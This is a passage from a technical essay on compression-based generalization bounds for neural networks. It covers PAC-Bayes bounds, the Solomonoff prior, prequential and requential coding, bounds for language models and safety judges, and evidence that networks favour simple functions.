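where λ is a positive number. At the best λ this equals the square root in the countable-hypothesis bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)). However, the user must fix λ before seeing the data, and the best value depends on a divergence that nobody knows until after training.

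All these versions share one drawback: they cover the average over Q, so a particular network drawn from Q may do worse.

### What the bound assumes

Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a limited range. Error rates qualify, but log loss does not, because it is infinite when a model gives probability zero to what happens. Even when the range is limited, a wide one loosens the bound, because the penalty is multiplied by the range's width, Δ. If losses can range over 20 bits, a penalty of 0.12 becomes 2.4 bits.

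The examples must also be independent draws from the source that will supply the new data. If 1,000 emails are ten copies each of 100 messages, n is 100, and the penalty is about 3.2 times as large as it would be for 1,000 different messages. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) starts from the same bound and assumption. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so applying the bound to language takes extra work.

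Finally, P must be fixed before the sample is seen. Otherwise one could train a network that memorizes the sample, then invent a programming language in which the single bit 0 means "this network". The penalty would be close to zero, but the bound would be false, because the proof divides the allowed probability of failure among programs according to a P chosen before the data arrive.

Blum and Langford (2003) relaxed this condition slightly. They pool the training and test examples and split the pool at random, so the prior may depend on the unlabeled inputs in the pool but not on the split. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use this set-up to replace file size with a quantity from the training run. They code the labels in blocks, each with a model trained on the earlier blocks (prequential coding), and count how many more bits this takes than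 coding all the labels with the final model. If the final model nearly fits its training labels, and a further condition holds that they can't check directly, the average number of extra bits is at least the average description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights comes from the distribution that the training procedure produces.

But that distribution depends on the split, so they must also describe the split. With 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this takes about 41,400 bits, which makes the guarantee vacuous. If a model were wrong on exactly 10,000 examples in the pool, the chance that a random split would put all of them in the test set is about 2^-41,400. If a hypothesis has a weight below that, its share of δ is too small for the bound to rule this out. The extra bits still track the generalization gap, with a correlation of about 0.92 across 540 networks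 trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection.

The bound holds even if the prior is wrong. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) describes the prior P as the learner's bias and assumes no relationship between it and the distribution of the data. The 95% confidence is the probability, over random draws of the sample, that the bound holds, not the probability that the hypothesis is correct. Training doesn't have to use the prior either. An engineer can train a network by any method, compress it afterwards and use the compressed file size in the bound.

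The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that simple hypotheses are more often true. A prior that favoured long, convoluted programs would give equally valid bounds, which would be tight whenever one of those programs fitted the data. The theorem also does not guarantee that a short program with a low empirical risk exists. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that a preference among hypotheses prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem.

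### The Solomonoff prior as a standard of comparison

If any compression scheme gives a valid bound, why use the Solomonoff prior at all? The reason is that no computable prior can beat it by more than the cost of describing that prior. For any computable P, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the inequality

K(h) ≤ log2(1/P(h)) + K(P) + a constant.

To prove it, we write a program for h in two pieces. The first piece takes K(P) bits and computes P. A fixed routine then builds a prefix-free code from P. The second piece is the code word for h, which takes about log2(1/P(h)) bits. The same argument works when every program also receives the architecture A.

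Suppose a specialist's prior takes 10,000 bits to describe and assigns a network a 30,000-bit code word. Ignoring the constant and ln(1/δ), the penalty at 60,000 examples is 0.416 with the specialist's prior and at most 0.481 with the Solomonoff prior. At a million examples, the penalties are 0.102 and at most 0.118.

The inequality also applies to priors chosen after training. A prior that puts all its weight on the trained network h has log2(1/P(h)) = 0, but K(P) is then at least K(h), up to a constant. The information has moved from the hypothesis into the prior, and under the Solomonoff prior it adds to the complexity term in either place.

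If a specialist fixed her prior P before seeing the data, using other knowledge, her bound is valid without a K(P) term and may be far better than the Solomonoff bound. If P takes a million bits to describe and there are only 60,000 examples, comparing the two bounds is useless, because those million bits alone would give a penalty of 2.4.

### How this differs from Solomonoff's own guarantee

The regret bound for Solomonoff's mixture uses the same weights, but it holds for any sequence, so the examples need not be independent. It limits the mixture's extra loss per symbol to an amount that shrinks as 1/n, while the penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

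The regret bound does not require independence because it only compares two predictors on the same data. The mixture has to predict each symbol before seeing it, so there is no gap between old and new data to estimate. The countable-hypothesis bound concerns unseen data, so it needs an assumption that connects those data to the sample, namely that both are drawn independently from one source.

The regret bound also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving both outcomes some probability. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails if we count mistakes instead. An adversary can construct a sequence on which guessing the mixture's more probable outcome is wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. The countable-hypothesis bound covers mistakes directly.

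Suppose spammers change their tactics after an engineer trains a filter. The new emails come from a different distribution than the training sample, so the filter's guarantee no longer applies. The regret bound would still hold for the mixture, which keeps learning from the labels of new emails, but it would be little help if no predictor with a short program could classify those emails well.

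## How tight are the bounds for real networks?

Most early generalization bounds for deep networks were vacuous, often by orders of magnitude. A useful bound needs a description of the network much shorter than the file of raw weights. This description can be a compressed version of the weights or an encoding of the training data, from which anyone with the training procedure can rebuild the network. Requential coding, a method from 2026, encodes artificial training data that the network generates itself.

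### Compressing the weights

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then searched around its weights for the wide distribution of low-loss weights that gave the best PAC-Bayes bound. Lotfi and colleagues report that the resulting error bound was 16.1% on handwritten digits sorted into two classes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this method retrains the network to improve the bound, which engineers don't normally do.

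Zhou and colleagues used standard compression tools instead. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Set most of the weights to zero (pruning).
2. Replace each remaining weight with the nearest value from a short list (quantization). With 16 values on the list, each weight takes 4 bits.
3. Store the list, the values and the positions of the remaining weights in a compressed file.
4. Add random noise to the remaining weights, as much as the network tolerates without losing accuracy, and subtract the bits that this tolerance saves under the bits-back argument.

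They applied this to LeNet-5, a small network with 431,000 weights that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They kept 1.5% of the weights, and the file came to 8.1 kilobytes. The noise adjustment reduced this to an effective 6.2 kilobytes, or about 51,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the error rate was at most 46%. (The Hoeffding penalty for a file of this size is 0.54, but they used a sharper formula of Catoni's.)

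They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their compressed network had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and an error bound of 96.5%. The bound is non-vacuous because random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is far above the pruned network's error rate of about 40% on held-out photographs.

Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter files by reducing the number of adjustable values before training starts. They write the network's weights as

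θ = θ0 + Pw,

where θ0 is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of d numbers. Training changes only w. The receiver can regenerate θ0 and P from a shared random seed, so the file needs to contain only w. Harder tasks need a larger d, so the length of the file depends on the task as well as on the size of the network.

They then quantize w to L levels, which they adjust during training along with w itself. Finally, they apply arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values and comes within about two bits of the entropy for the whole list. If the values have an entropy of H bits each, the file takes at most

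⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log2 d⌉) + 2 bits,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The middle term pays for the levels and their frequencies. For example, 1,000 numbers with 7 levels and an entropy of 2 bits take 2,184 bits, or 273 bytes. A network with 500,000 weights at 32 bits each would take 16 million bits without compression.

Their best MNIST bound came from a file of 0.38 kilobytes, 94% smaller than Zhou and colleagues' file. The table gives upper bounds on the error rate, each with 95% confidence. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two CIFAR collections contain small colour photographs.

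| Data set | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues' method | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues compressed their network to a 46-kilobyte file, 87% smaller than the earlier one, but the bound improved by only three percentage points. The Hoeffding penalty at that size is about 0.33, so the network, compressed too far to stay accurate, must have misclassified more than half of its training images.

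### Where the 16.6% comes from

The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 is the best known of these results, but its prior is chosen using some of the data. Lotfi and colleagues split the sample to keep the prior independent of the examples used in the bound. They train a network on the first part and choose a prior that favours networks close to it. They then adapt the network to the second part and compute the bound from that part alone.

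However, the best bounds came from networks that hardly changed in the second stage. Describing the change then takes almost no bits, and the bound reduces to testing a finished network on examples it has not seen. A plain Hoeffding bound on such a held-out test was at least as good as several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with priors of this kind. Nearly all the learning happened in the first stage, whose complexity the bound doesn't include.

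If the prior uses no CIFAR-10 images, the bound is 58.2%. It drops to 35.1% if the prior favours weights close to those of a network trained on ImageNet. This second bound counts everything the network learned from CIFAR-10, but not what it had already learned from ImageNet.

### Coding the training data

The length of a weight file can be a poor measure of what a network has learned. If a network with a billion weights trains on a handful of examples, anyone with those examples, the random seed and the training program can rebuild the network exactly. The examples might fit into a few kilobytes, but the weight file would take 500 megabytes at 4 bits per weight.

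Prequential coding uses the training data as the description. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch in −log2 P(batch) bits, using the model's current probabilities. The receiver decodes the batch, and both then train their copies of the model on it. The copies stay identical, so the sender can encode the second batch with the improved model, and so on. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model.

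The code length of each batch is the model's log loss on that batch just before training on it. The total code length is therefore the area under the loss curve. The code is a valid description of the model, but it can be very long. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected code length into the entropy of the data and the total divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution. The entropy part keeps growing as long as training continues, even if the model has stopped learning.

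Researchers often estimate the model's share of the full code by subtracting the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same data. This leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a language model trains once on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If its loss averages 4 bits per token during training and the final model averages 3.5 bits on the same tokens, the full code takes 4 billion bits and the estimate for the model is 0.5 billion bits, or 5 bits per weight if the model has 100 million weights.

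### Why the subtraction is only an estimate

The subtraction resembles a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, due to Kolmogorov and Levin, which is known as symmetry of information. For any two strings x and y,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x),

up to a term that grows only logarithmically with K(x, y), the complexity of the pair. One direction is easy, because a program for x followed by a program that computes y from x will print both.

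For the other direction, suppose the pair (x, y) has complexity m, and that x has about 2^k partners, meaning strings that could replace y without raising the pair's complexity above m. Given x, m and k, a program can list these partners by running all programs of at most m bits in parallel, so about k bits are enough to pick out y by its position in the list. At most 2^m pairs have complexity m or less, so at most about 2^(m−k) strings can have as many partners as x. A program given m and k can list those strings too, and pick out x with about m − k bits. The two descriptions together take about m bits, plus a logarithmic amount for stating m and k.

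If x is the trained model and y is its training data, the theorem gives

K(model) ≈ K(model, data) − K(data|model).

The prequential code length is an upper bound on K(model, data), if we take the training procedure as given. The final model's code length for the data is an upper bound on K(data|model). Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of K(model), but the difference between two upper bounds can be too large or too small. If the prequential code is 20 million bits longer than necessary and the final model's code for the data is 50 million bits longer than necessary, the estimate is 30 million bits too low. Also, no decoder could rebuild the model from the remaining bits alone. The generalization bound requires the length of a real code, or an upper bound on that length, so we can't use the estimate in it.

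Yang and colleagues call this difference the prequential regret. Their guarantee that its average is at least the average description length of the trained weights requires that

Q(labels | inputs, weights) ≥ T(labels | inputs, weights).

Here Q is the probability that the trained network assigns to its training labels. T is the probability that those were the training labels, given the weights that training produced. Q is high when the network fits its training data closely, and T is low when many sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The condition fails if the network fits badly, and it can also fail if the network memorizes so much that the labels can be inferred from its weights.

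The estimate failed for three of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. These networks fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, and their regret was negative, which is impossible for a description length.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem limits only the average description length. That guarantee is already vacuous, and Yang and colleagues loosen it further by multiplying the average regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at δ = 5%, to get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

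The regret still predicts overfitting better than the rival measures. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the generalization gap in log loss was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best rival and 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights. On CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation was also above 0.9. Computing the regret requires no held-out data, but it does require training on successively larger portions of the sample, in up to 40 blocks.

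### Requential coding

Prequential coding uses bits to encode the exact examples that the model trained on, although a different random sample from the same source would often have produced an equally good model. Qiu and colleagues' method saves bits by transmitting a random sample of the right kind instead of one fixed in advance.

It uses two models. The teacher trains on real data, and the student is the model to be described. At each step:

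1. The student generates a long series of candidate batches from its own probabilities. The sender and receiver share a random seed, so both can produce the same series.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the position of that candidate in the series.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the chosen batch.

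The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If a batch is r times as probable under the teacher as under the student, the sender will typically have to search through about r candidates to find it, and stating its position takes about log2 r bits. Averaged over the teacher's distribution, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. With the best selection rules, the average message takes at most

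KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence for the whole batch. The last two terms hardly matter for batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and the student predicts 0.2, prequential coding uses 0.522 bits per flip, mostly to encode the coin's randomness. Requential coding uses about 0.053 bits per flip on a long batch if the teacher has the true bias. Once the student has learned the bias, the divergence between teacher and student is zero and requential coding uses only a small constant overhead per message, while prequential coding still uses 0.469 bits per flip.

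The teacher should be better than the student but not too different from it. Qiu and colleagues give both models the same architecture and starting weights. They average the teacher's weights over recent training steps, because the student would otherwise use bits to follow random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and train it on real data until its loss returns to its level before the reset. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student.

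Sending a model this way would be impractically slow, because for a batch with a divergence of 1,000 bits, the sender would need to search about 2^1,000 candidates. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code length without searching. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training data as the search would, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. A generalization bound requires only that the code exists, even if running the encoder is infeasible. The length of an actual message would vary randomly around the calculated total, but for one model with 100 million weights, they estimate a 99% probability that the variation stays below 1%.

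They tested the method on models with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or image pixels. Requential coding needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The whole requential code took fewer than 4 bits per weight on all three data sets, while the full prequential code was longer than a file that stores each weight in 32 bits. The prequential estimate was still well above the requential length after the subtraction.

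### Bounds for language models

We usually measure language models by their log loss on next-token prediction. The countable-hypothesis bound is hard to apply here because log loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Smoothing solves the first problem. If we mix a model's prediction with a small share α of a uniform guess over its vocabulary of V tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log2(V/α). With 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the maximum is 18.9 bits.

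*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It avoided the second problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples, which makes n much smaller than the number of tokens. It got short descriptions by combining random subspaces with LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. In 2024, many of the same researchers published a bound that counts individual tokens as data points, using an inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. With this bound, they could use less restrictive compression methods, including ordinary quantization of the trained model, and so cover larger models.

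Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token bound by taking the variance of the loss into account. They studied models trained with the most efficient balance between size and data, which is about 20 tokens per weight. Qiu and colleagues give the main form of the bound as

expected risk ≤ empirical risk + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

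The risks are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The expected risk is that of the smoothed model. Σ is a non-negative term that depends on the variance of the loss. C is the description length per training token, also in nats, plus a tiny term that accounts for the probability that the bound fails.

With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 4 ln 2 / 20, or 0.139. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the penalty is at least 2.0 nats, even without Σ. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, which leaves ample room for a non-vacuous bound. At 1 bit per weight, the penalty without Σ falls to 0.64 nats.

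Since the ratio of tokens to weights is fixed, a larger model gets a smaller penalty only if something else improves. Finzi and colleagues found that larger models have lower loss variance and lose less accuracy when quantized to a given number of bits. They also argued that the information in a model grows more slowly than its number of weights.

Qiu and colleagues supported that argument with a valid code. They inserted the requential code length into the same bound and compared the result with the bound for an idealized model, quantized to 4 bits per weight with no loss of accuracy. The requential bound was better for compute-optimal models, and it improved as the models grew. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts web text one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 96 characters, the certified gap between empirical and expected risk was 0.26 nats. A code of 4 bits per weight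 would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats. By the formula, a gap of 0.26 nats requires a code of less than about half a bit per weight.

With the smallest models excluded, the number of bits per weight fell as a power law in model size. If this trend continues beyond the models studied, which had at most about a billion weights, the penalty will approach zero for very large models.

The expected risk in this theorem is the average loss on a newly drawn next token after each context in the training text. This is narrower than the standard meaning. Users will usually give the model contexts from other documents, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

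### Bounds for language-model judges

Some of the tightest compression bounds so far are for a more limited task, labelling a model's response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), the hypothesis is a judge, a second model that does this labelling. The paper adapts existing judges of 0.6 to 8 billion weights to four collections of labelled examples.

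They use the Solomonoff prior explicitly, giving each judge h a prior probability proportional to 2^-K(h|M). The decoder M includes the original judge with all its weights, so the description needs to cover only the changes. In the most extreme case, they adjust one number in each of 32 layers and store each adjustment in 2 bits, which takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so they use one scale for the whole network, which brings the total to 80 bits. With 792 examples, the Hoeffding penalty for a description of that length is about 0.20.

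The table shows ranges over five judges, and all bounds are at 95% confidence. Ordinary LoRA adaptations had lower test error, but all their bounds were vacuous.

| Collection | Examples | Test error, compact adaptation | Error bound, compact adaptation | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% | 8–12% |
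| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% | 11–12% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% | 14–15% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within about two percentage points of the test error. Ordinary LoRA files for that dataset took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, which is too many to give a useful bound even with 300,000 examples.

These figures measure only part of a judge's complexity, because the penalty leaves out the original model, which may have billions of weights and may have already learned most of the task. The guarantee would fail if the developers had trained that model on the examples used for the bound, but Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any such overlap.

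They also compared their compression bounds with bounds from held-out test data. Holding out about 10% of the data gave better bounds than compression on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and on Aegis about 1% was enough. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three percentage points of each other. But compression leaves all the labelled examples available for training, which matters most when there are few of them.

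### Real labels and random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly labelled pictures. The networks fitted all the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. With real labels, the same architecture and training method had produced networks that generalized well. So a complexity measure that gives the same value in both cases can't explain generalization.

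The number of weights fails this test, and so does the size of a file that stores each weight in 4 bits. A good description length should pass it, because a network that memorizes random labels must contain them, and random labels have no short description.

Zhou and colleagues pruned 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomized. In every case they could remove half of the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With stronger pruning, training accuracy fell faster for networks that had learned a larger fraction of random labels. Moderate compression is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has memorized its data.

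Lotfi and colleagues' method clearly distinguishes real CIFAR-10 labels from shuffled ones. Their networks of 500,000 weights had non-vacuous bounds with the real labels, but with shuffled labels the bound was 100% at every value of d. When d was small, the networks couldn't fit the shuffled labels, and when d was large enough for the networks to fit them, the file was longer than the list of labels.

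They also shuffled the pixels of the images without changing the labels. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in neighbouring pixels, normally gets a better bound than a fully connected network, which makes no use of the pixels' arrangement. Shuffling reversed this order. The convolutional network became much harder to compress, while the fully connected one was unaffected.

The prequential regret should also distinguish real from random labels. If n labels are random with k equally likely classes, no model can predict a new block from the earlier ones, so the prequential code takes at least n log2 k bits on average. Encoding the labels with a final network that has memorized them takes almost no bits, so the regret is at least about n log2 k bits, as it should be for memorization. But Yang and colleagues' condition may fail in this case, since the network's weights can reveal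 the labels.

The closest experiment for requential coding used repeated data instead of random labels. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew and the complexity penalty rose faster than the loss fell, so the best bound came after about one pass through the data. Counting a fixed number of bits per weight would have shown no increase in complexity, because the number of weights stayed the same.

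### The compressed model and the original

All these bounds apply to the model that the receiver decodes. For Zhou and colleagues, that model is a pruned and quantized network with noise in its weights. For Lotfi and colleagues, it is a network trained in a random subspace, and for requential coding it is the student. The network that an engineer would normally train may be more accurate, but the bound does not cover it.

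The original and compressed models can agree well on the training examples and still differ on new inputs, so that agreement is not enough to transfer the guarantee. The original's error rate is at most the compressed model's error rate plus the fraction of new inputs on which the two disagree. Estimating that fraction requires fresh inputs, but not labels. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a compressed network's performance can be used to bound the original's.

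Lamb and colleagues propose using the compressed judge itself, which avoids the problem but loses some accuracy. On BeaverTails, the compressed judges' test error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary LoRA judges.

### From a valid bound to an explanation

If we only want to know how often a network will be wrong, a held-out test is hard to improve on. With 10,000 independent test examples, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.012 at 95% confidence, and we don't need to compress anything. But we can't learn from the test why the network does well. Lamb and colleagues note that a thousand-bit adaptation and a million-bit one get the same guarantee from a held-out test if they make the same number of mistakes.

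Even loose compression bounds can help explain generalization, because researchers can change one factor and see whether the description gets shorter. Some researchers have argued that networks generalize because each training step uses a small random batch of examples. Lotfi and colleagues compared this with training on all the examples at every step. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for one architecture were 74.7% with random batches and 75.3% without. On MNIST, they were 11.6% and 11.2%. Random batches therefore aren't necessary for finding networks with short descriptions, at least in these two cases.

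Such comparisons can mislead if the compression method is poor. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds were better for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalize better in practice. They suggested that better compression might reverse the order. Requential coding did this for language models. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Some of this advantage may come from the extra computation larger models use during decoding, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller models could also be compressed further with more computation.

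A long description is also weak evidence that a network generalizes poorly, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. The bounds for the ordinary LoRA judges were vacuous even though the judges had test errors of 14% to 15% on BeaverTails.

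## Do neural networks favour functions with short programs?

A generalization bound is tight for a network with a short description, but it doesn't explain why training would find such a network. One possibility is that there are weights that compute simple functions and take few bits to describe. A stronger claim is that random weights compute simple functions more often than complex ones. A third is that gradient descent, the usual training method, leads to simple functions as it adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, because weights that compute a simple function can exist even if random weights almost never compute it, and gradient descent can fail to find them.

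### Short programs written as weights

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) defines a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and converts each program into a network that gives the same answers for all inputs up to a chosen limit N. The network's weights are very repetitive, so a simple compression scheme can describe them in a number of bits that grows only polynomially with the program's length.

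Suppose someone labels n random whole numbers between 1 and N as prime or not prime, then picks the network with the shortest description among those that get every label right. A program that tests for primes takes only a few lines, so the chosen network also has a short description. Few networks have descriptions that short, so a counting argument like the union bound shows that the error rate on new numbers is at most of order (ln N)/n. About one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" has an error rate of about 1/ln N. The bound is therefore informative only when n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 191 when N is a million.

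This theorem assumes that somebody has found the network with the shortest description. Engineers don't look for that network, but they do routinely use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short programs are closely related for one kind of network. This network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but it applies the same layers repeatedly and gains one more position of memory on each pass, so it can imitate any Turing machine. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ.

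Divide each weight by δ and add up the absolute values (or the squares, for which the result is the same). Let S(f) be the smallest total for which some network of this kind computes the function f. Musat's theorem is that

S(f) ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. If a network has S non-zero weights, we can remove unused neurons and list the positions of the weights using about log2 S bits each. The values add comparatively little, so the network has a description of about S log2 S bits, and S can't be much smaller than the formula gives. Conversely, we can store a program of n bits by choosing which weights to make non-zero in a large grid of zeros. Each choice stores close to log2 n bits when n is very large, so about n/log2 n non-zero weights are enough. A small circuit reads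 the grid, and the rest of the network runs the program.

The approximation is poor for programs of realistic length. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, while the grid in Musat's proof would need about 375,000.

With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible weights also give a two-part code almost as short as the shortest one, again in the limit of very complex tasks. But most networks in use don't loop in this way. For networks without loops, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Jacot that relates a measure of weight size to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. A small circuit always has a fairly short description, but a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous circuit.

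Shaw and colleagues replace weight decay with a training objective that measures description length directly. They call an objective asymptotically optimal if its minimum is at most a constant number of bits above the shortest two-part code that programs can achieve within given time and memory limits, however high those limits are. They show that transformers have such objectives by using a compiler that turns programs into weights. A few weights act as an interpreter, and a series of adjustable inputs placed before the real input stores the program. The prior then only has to give these weights a code about as long as the program.

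### What random weights compute

The clearest evidence about random weights comes from a system small enough to sample thoroughly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 output bits describes a function, and there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function the network computed each time. As a stand-in for K, they used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to zip compression and gives low values to lists with many repeated patterns.

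When a random network had weights of ordinary size, the probability that it computed a function f fell roughly as 2^-K(f), like the Solomonoff prior. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These two effects almost cancel, so the network's function was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions would be more probable overall than simple ones. If the probability of a function of complexity K fell as 2^-0.9K, then functions with 100 more bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as probable. Mingard and colleagues tested a weaker bias using networks with the tanh activation function, where drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. When they made the distribution eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still, by their estimate, about 10^25 times as probable as the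 average function, but random networks almost always computed complex functions.

They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the networks with ordinary weights had much lower error than those with wide weights. Both did badly on very complex targets. The networks with ordinary weights usually found functions simpler than the target, while those with wide weights usually found more complex ones.

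In another test, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the target's complexity, the random learner's error rose steadily, while the error of the networks with ordinary weights hardly changed. These networks rarely produced the complex functions that the lower limits had excluded.

The experiment varies the bias while keeping the architecture fixed, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and good generalization. It provides less evidence about program length, because a Lempel–Ziv measure would treat 128 binary digits of π as complex, even though a short program can compute π. For strings this short, the choice of universal machine can also change the Kolmogorov complexity by more than the length of the string. The experiment shows a bias towards functions with repetitive lists of outputs, which are only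 some of the functions with short programs.

Larger networks behaved similarly in a less direct test. On the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution also led to higher test error. For the digits, Mingard and colleagues checked that random networks with more widely spread weights computed more complex functions, measuring complexity by an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

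For language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of two symbols with GPT-2 models whose weights were still random. They measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 010101 has a complexity of 2. For sequences of ten symbols, the random models produced simple ones far more often than complex ones. For sequences of 100 symbols the effect was tiny, as their averages over 100,000 sequences show:

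| Source of the sequences | Random weights | After training on text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Fair coin flips, for comparison | 98.36 | |

With so many samples, the gap between 98.00 and 98.36 can't be chance, but nearly all of the trained models' preference for simple sequences came from training.

There is also some theory for why random weights should favour simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and co-workers that functions much narrower networks can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weights. If we drew random weights until a wide network fitted the data, it would therefore probably compute a function that a narrow network could. It is unknown whether this extends to all functions with short programs.

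For Musat's looped transformers, the answer is partly negative. Suppose we choose all the weights independently from one distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the average number of non-zero weights does too, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If that average stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. The theorem about the smallest possible weights therefore doesn't easily extend to random weights, though Musat leaves open whether some distribution in the first case could still favour short programs.

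The logarithm in the theorem also means that weights shrinking exponentially with S(f) can't be rescaled into probabilities. S(f) is about K/log2 K for a function of complexity K, and there are roughly 2^K such functions. Their number grows faster than the weights shrink, so the total weight is infinite.

### Volume in place of program length

Singular learning theory studies how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the same predictions. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses this volume as a substitute for program length. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform distribution over all weights within some range and updates it by Bayes' rule. Pick any particular weights w\* and a tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the weight space in which the network's log-probabilities are within ε bits of those for w\*, on every possible input. Bushnaq shows that, after N examples,

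expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w\* + log2(1/V) + Nε.

The proof uses dominance, as in Solomonoff's theory. The weights in this region make up a fraction V of the mixture, and each has a loss at most ε bits per example higher than that of w\*.

For example, suppose that ten weights must each lie in a window one-thousandth as wide as their range, and the other weights don't matter. Then V is 1,000^-10, and log2(1/V) is about 100 bits, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. If ε is 0.001 bits, 10,000 examples add another 10 bits.

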